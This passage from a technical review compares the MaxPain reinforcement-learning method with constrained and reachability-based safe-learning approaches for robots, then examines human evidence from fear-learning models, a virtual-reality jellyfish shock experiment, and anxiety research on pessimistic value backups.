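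Simsir and colleagues' tests are closer to MaxPain's mazes. In two of them, a simulated robot drove to a series of targets among eight hazard zones. Each step inside a zone cost 1, and the budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time in the zones and still count as safe. With a car-like robot, their method's costs ended close to that budget. In both tasks, it earned the highest average reward of the methods tested. In two other tasks, where the robot circled between boundary walls, the method had the highest reward and the lowest cost.

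Jiang and colleagues combined the two approaches by using the reachability value as the cost in a Lagrangian learner. In simulation, the car avoided the obstacle in every run, with or without reachability. It got past the obstacle and back under control in 100% of runs with the reachability cost, compared with 70% when the cost reflected only the current margin. With only ten random seeds per method, this difference could be due to chance.

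### MaxPain's side of the comparison

MaxPain doesn't need a model of the robot's motion, a safety margin or a safe controller to take over in an emergency. Lagrangian learners don't need these either, so MaxPain's practical advantage over them is that it doesn't need a constraint budget.

This helps when nobody can name a sensible limit, or when the robot can't meet it. If hazards block every path to the goal, as in an extreme case that *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* mentions, no policy can reach it safely. A constrained learner with a strict budget will raise λ until the robot stops trying, while a MaxPain robot can still risk a scrape to reach the goal if it is valuable enough. In return, the designer gives up control over the collision rate. People can discuss and check a requirement such as "no more than one collision in fifty runs", but they have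 to run the robot and count to find out how many collisions w = 0.3 produces.

MaxPain may also have an advantage at the start of training, because it gives weight to pain from the first bump. Simsir and colleagues' λ begins at zero and changes only when episodes finish, so their learner ignores costs at first. A designer could get part of MaxPain's benefit by starting λ higher.

Other methods also work without a budget. *ROSARL* (2023) keeps a single reward signal and calculates the penalty for unsafe states from the difference between the highest and lowest values the learner has seen. In the door-frame example, with a goal worth 5, the penalty would be at least 5, well above the 1.22 needed to make the robot take the clean route. The penalty would also grow if the designer doubled the reward for arriving, so the designer would not have to guess a fixed value. *Designing Control Barrier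 Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) reports that penalties in the reward can steer robots towards safer behaviour, but that such methods provide safety only on average.

Nobody appears to have tested MaxPain against a constrained or reachability-based learner. Wang and Uchibe's 2026 robot experiments compared klDMP with DQN, soft Q-learning and softDMP, none of which has a safety limit. Figures from separate papers can't replace a direct comparison, because a collision rate in a maze, time spent in a hazard zone and crashes from supposedly safe starting points measure different things.

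A fair test could use the same Turtlebot3 mazes. The experimenters would train Deep MaxPain, measure its final collision rate, and set that rate as the limit for a Lagrangian learner. With the final collision rates matched, route lengths would show which method takes fewer unnecessary detours, and the total number of collisions during training would show which one learns more safely. To include a reachability-based method, they would need a faster robot that can't stop instantly.

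## Evidence from human behaviour under threat of pain

Elfwing and Seymour proposed MaxPain both as a method for robots and as an account of how people learn from pain. The closest human test is in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, by Mahajan, Tong, Lee and Seymour. They found that a separate prediction of punishment, whose influence changed over time, helped explain how 28 people responded to the threat of electric shocks. But that prediction did not use MaxPain's worst-case backup, which nobody appears to have tested in people.

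### A fear learner beside an ordinary learner

The model has two parts. The instrumental learner estimates the value of actions from their results, using ordinary Q-learning with punishment counted as negative reward. The Pavlovian learner predicts how much punishment tends to follow a situation, and this prediction triggers a reflex to withdraw.

The original model stores fear as a positive amount. Written as zero or below, like the pain values, the fear value F of a situation s changes as follows:

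F(s) ← F(s) + α [ r⁻ + γ F(s′) − F(s) ]

It then raises the scores of withdrawal actions only:

withdrawal: score = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) − ω F(s)

any other action: score = (1 − ω) Q(s, a)

The weight ω is the share given to fear, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising MaxPain's w. Suppose an agent is on a painful square with a fear value of −0.3, where carrying on has an instrumental value of 0.6 and retreating has 0.5. At ω = 0.1, carrying on scores higher, with 0.54 against 0.48. At ω = 0.5, retreating scores higher, with 0.40 against 0.30.

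The weight can be fixed, or it can depend on how surprising recent outcomes have been. In the adjustable version, the model keeps a running average Ω of the size of the instrumental learner's prediction errors δ:

Ω ← Ω + α_Ω α [ |δ| − Ω ]

ω = kΩ, up to a maximum of 1

Psychologists call this average Pearce-Hall associability, and the model uses it as a rough measure of uncertainty. Fear has more influence when outcomes are hard to predict and less once the agent has learned what to expect.

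Good and bad surprises count equally towards ω, the adjustable weight on fear. In the main maze simulation, α was 0.1, α_Ω was 0.6 and k was 6.5. Ω started at zero, so fear had no influence at first. A first painful square, worth −0.1, would raise ω to only 0.04, while a first arrival at the goal, worth 1, would add about 0.39. The adjustable weight therefore does little to protect the agent from its first injuries.

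The fear update uses F(s′), the fear value of the situation the agent actually reaches, with no min operator. F therefore predicts the punishment that follows from the agent's current behaviour, much as SARSA would. This means that F, unlike MaxPain's pain value, fades as the agent learns to avoid harm.

### Fixed and adjustable fear in simulated mazes

In the main simulation, an agent crossed a grid with painful squares to reach a goal worth 1. One move in ten slipped sideways. The researchers totalled the pain and the steps over 1,000 episodes, then averaged these totals over ten runs.

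Of the three fixed weights tested, 0.5 gave the least pain, but the agent needed more steps than at 0.1. At 0.9 the agent lost track of the goal, and because an episode ended only when it reached the goal, it did badly on both pain and steps. The adjustable weight kept pain almost as low as the fixed weight of 0.5, with far fewer steps. The adjustable weight settled at about 0.42 because the random slips kept producing surprises.

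Two further mazes show how a fixed weight changes what the agent learns:

- In a T-shaped maze, one arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to a reward of 1 behind a painful patch that cost at least 0.5. Without fear, the agent went to each about equally often. With more fear it favoured the small reward, and the value of the large one spread less far through the maze.
- In a maze with three routes, more fear reduced total pain up to a weight of about 0.7. Above that, the agent spent so long searching the painless squares that random slips could leave it with more pain overall.

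An adjustable weight also helped when the researchers moved the goal to another corner after 500 episodes. The agent with an adjustable weight found the new goal efficiently, while the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 adapted more slowly. In another test, agents could choose to stay still in a place that kept hurting them, and those with constant fear often failed to leave. The pain-only agent in the U-maze had also stayed where it was, but its squares were safe.

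The appendix to *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* includes the wall maze from the 2017 MaxPain paper. The best fixed weight differed between mazes, and an adjustable weight could balance pain and steps in each. However, the researchers ran their own model, not MaxPain, so this does not replicate the 2017 result.

The comparison also gives the adjustable weight an advantage, because the researchers searched for good values of k and α_Ω in each maze but tried only three fixed weights in the main maze. A fixed weight of 0.3 or 0.4 might have narrowed the gap. The results do support the researchers' claim, which is only that some settings of the adjustable weight ease the trade-off.

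One of the journal's reviewers raised a more basic objection, published with *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, that the simulations don't show a separate fear system is necessary, because a plain Q-learner with heavier punishments might behave the same way. It probably would in the T-maze, where doubling the punishments would raise the total punishment for reaching the larger reward to at least 1, cancelling the reward's whole value. The researchers conceded that they had not shown a fear system to be necessary, but argued that it is a plausible way for a brain to give punishment more weight, since its neural basis is better known than that of punishment sensitivity.

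The same reviewer pointed out that the agent isn't strictly safe, because a large enough expected reward can still lead it to its death. MaxPain's weighted sum has this weakness too. Another reviewer noted that the agent needs training in advance to learn which moves count as withdrawal, and that this training would expose it to a great deal of danger. The researchers treat the training as a stand-in for evolution. A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designers would have to supply the reflexes or train them in simulation.

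### The jellyfish experiment

The human experiment took place in virtual reality. A jellyfish appeared in front of the participant and turned one of four colours. The participant then had about two seconds to touch it or pull their hand back, and might receive a shock through an electrode on the ring finger. The researchers set each participant's shock at 80% of the strongest level they were willing to tolerate throughout the experiment.

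Each participant completed 240 trials, 60 with each colour:

| Jellyfish | Safer action, first half | Safer action, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touch | Touch |
| 2 | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| 3 | Neither | Touch |
| 4 | Neither | Withdraw |

The safer action led to a shock 20% of the time and the other action 80% of the time. When neither was safer, each led to a shock half the time. One of the 30 people recruited withdrew, and the researchers excluded another who had fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition.

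The remaining 28 received 89 shocks on average. They would have received about 120 by choosing at random and about 66 by choosing correctly whenever possible. Their average corresponds to choosing correctly on roughly 79% of the trials where the choice mattered.

If fear triggers withdrawal, people should sometimes pull back from a jellyfish they ought to touch. They should also withdraw faster and approach more slowly, especially while outcomes are unpredictable. The direct measures of these effects were not statistically significant. The bias towards withdrawal in people's choices came closest to significance (p = 0.0504), but it did not decline significantly in the second half as expected (p = 0.76). People did clearly tend to touch the jellyfish in general.

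The evidence for the model therefore comes from fitting four versions of it to the data. The simplest version learned action values from shocks. The second added a constant preference for touching or withdrawing. The last two added fear, one with a fixed weight and the other with an adjustable weight. To explain response times, the researchers assumed that evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one action. The difference between the two actions' scores sets how fast it builds, so fear speeds withdrawing and slows touching.

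These are the scores on a measure of how well each version predicts data left out of the fitting. Lower is better:

| Version | Choices | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Action values only | 8201.5 | 12539.1 |
| With constant preference | 7960.0 | 12303.0 |
| With fear, fixed weight | 7947.8 | 12296.4 |
| With fear, adjustable weight | 7863.8 | 12205.5 |

The constant preference, which is unrelated to fear, made the largest difference. Fear with a fixed weight added little, but letting the weight vary improved the score by 84 points for choices and 91 for choices and response times together. The improvement is small when spread over 6,720 choices, as the typical probability that the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 55.4% with a fixed weight to 55.7% with an adjustable one. The best version matched response times well for withdrawing but less well for approaching.

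It's also unclear whether uncertainty drives the change. The fitted weight fell during the experiment, but so did anything else that fades with practice, such as nervousness about the equipment. None of the four versions had a weight that simply declined with time. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable in the second half. They also recorded brain activity, muscle activity and skin conductance, but movement made those signals too noisy to use, so the study has no independent measure of fear.

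The reviewers questioned how far the human evidence generalises. One called the task artificial, asking who would keep touching a jellyfish after dozens of stings, and where in nature pulling away from one leads to a sting. Another thought the human testing was limited but sufficient to show that the model can account for behaviour in one task. In its overall assessment, the journal rated the evidence convincing.

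The results support one part of MaxPain's design, a prediction of punishment that is separate from the values of actions and has an adjustable influence. The experiment can't show whether people keep punishment separate from reward, because no choice earned a reward and both learners learned only from shocks. It also can't test any kind of backup, because each trial ended after one action and there was no next action to make a best-case or worst-case assumption about.

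A smaller study in the same paper did involve several steps. Sixteen people walked through a virtual maze with three routes, where some areas gave shocks. The researchers compared their total steps with their total shocks, but left separating the systems behind such behaviour to later work.

### Combining values learned separately

Two of the researchers have since questioned how a brain could combine values that it learns separately. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) show that adding the values can lead to the wrong choice even when each is correct by itself. In their example, an animal wants two kinds of juice equally. Going left is worth 3.5 overall and going right 4.5, but adding the two Q-learning values gives 5 for both directions. Q-learning calculates each value as if the animal will pursue only that juice from then on, which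 it can't do for both juices.

MaxPain's sum has the same fault, because its reward and pain values are also calculated for different future behaviour. Learning both values from actual behaviour avoids the contradiction, but in Mahajan and Seymour's simulations, the learned value of one juice became unreliable while the agent was pursuing the other. The fear value in the maze simulations is also learned from actual behaviour, so it could become unreliable in the same way when the agent's priorities change.

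Mahajan and Seymour's solution is a softened backup that penalises the agent for departing from a default pattern of behaviour. If the default is random, this backup is the mellow-max operator that softDMP uses. But softDMP reverses the operator for pain, so that it leans towards the worst next action, whereas Mahajan and Seymour's version leans towards the best next action in every channel. The theory from Seymour, MaxPain's co-inventor, therefore keeps the separate channels but drops the worst-case backup.

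They also combine the values differently:

combined value = τ log [ w₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/τ) ]

With the softened values, this rule gives the best behaviour for a reward signal combined in the same way. It suits two juices, because an action scores well if it is good for either. It would be a poor way to combine reward with pain, because it limits how much pain can lower an action's value. With equal weights and τ = 0.5, an action with a reward value of 0 and a pain value of −1 gets a combined value of −0.28. A pain value of −100 lowers it only to −0.35. Mahajan and Seymour also simulated ordinary addition with softened values, which did better than adding Q-learning values and would not have this limit.

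In their 2026 review, Mahajan and Seymour suggest another way to set the balance between reward and punishment systems, which is to give more control to whichever has been predicting more reliably. No one appears to have tried this with MaxPain.

### Pessimistic backups and anxiety

The nearest human evidence for a worst-case backup comes from research on anxiety. In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) propose that anxious people expect that they will fail to avoid danger later. They model this with Gaskett's blend of the values of the best and worst next actions, where κ is the weight on the worst. Their simulated agents choose the best action at every step but value it as if they will choose badly afterwards.

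The main example is a game in which each pump of a balloon earns a point but may burst it, which loses all the points. Anxious people tend to stop earlier. Suppose a player has 5 points, the next pump has a 5% chance of bursting the balloon, and the one after that has a 90% chance. Pumping once and then stopping gains 0.7 points on average. But a player who gives 20% weight to making the second pump as well values the first at about −0.3 points and so stops now.

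The same assumption reproduced several other patterns in the simulations. Fear spread from a dangerous square to distant ones. Agents refused an early loss that led to a larger gain, because they expected to miss the gain. During learning, predicted harm could spread until the agent stopped acting, which Zorowitz and colleagues compare to anxiety developing into depression. They also suggest that anxiety returns after treatment because correcting the belief about future mistakes doesn't immediately correct all the values learned under it.

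Most of this shows only that a pessimistic backup could produce anxious behaviour, since they did not fit the model to individual people's choices. One experiment they cite, by Fung and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether it does. People gathered points while a virtual predator approached. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked immediately. A pessimistic backup predicts this difference because it affects only choices that have further choices after them. A general dislike of danger would more naturally affect responses to both kinds of predator.

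Even so, Zorowitz and colleagues point out that expecting the world to be hostile, or being unsure what situation one is in, produces much the same behaviour as expecting one's own mistakes, so those beliefs could also explain the result. Their model combines reward and punishment in a single value and gives the worst case only partial weight. Their results therefore don't specifically support MaxPain's separate pain channel or its pure minimum.

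Differences between patients and healthy people in simpler tasks don't settle the matter either. In *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017) studied 101 people, with and without mood or anxiety disorders, who had to respond or hold back under threat of shock. This kind of task, like the jellyfish experiment, concerns immediate responses, not beliefs about later ones.

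### A task that could test the worst case

Mahajan and Seymour say it is an open question how to distinguish pessimism about one's own future choices from sensitivity to rare bad outcomes. The second explanation has some support from human data. They report that Gagne and Dayan fitted a model based on the worst outcomes to people's choices in a two-step task and found that many people were highly risk-averse.

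A simple choice could separate the two. Option A leads to two clearly marked buttons, one that always gives a shock and one that never does. Option B gives a 5% chance of a shock straight away, with no further choice. For a person who always presses the right button, and counting a shock as −1 with no discounting, the options have these values:

| Way of valuing the options | Option A | Option B | Choice |
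|---|---|---|---|
| Best-case backup | 0 | −0.05 | A |
| The jellyfish model's fear value | 0 | −0.05 | A |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | 0 | −1 | A |
| Worst-case backup | −1 | −0.05 | B |

Experimenters could measure how pessimistic a person is by raising the chance of a shock in option B. Someone who switches to A at 30% behaves as if κ were 0.3, once the experimenters allow for how often that person actually presses the wrong button. A person who cared only about pain and used MaxPain's pure minimum would keep choosing B until a shock was certain.

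A version with money could test for separate channels. Option A would lead to a choice between £1 and nothing, and option B would pay a smaller sum for certain. A person who learned a single value with κ = 0.3 would choose B whenever it paid more than 70p. Someone who learned as MaxPain does would choose A over any sum below £1, but would still avoid the shock buttons in the first version.
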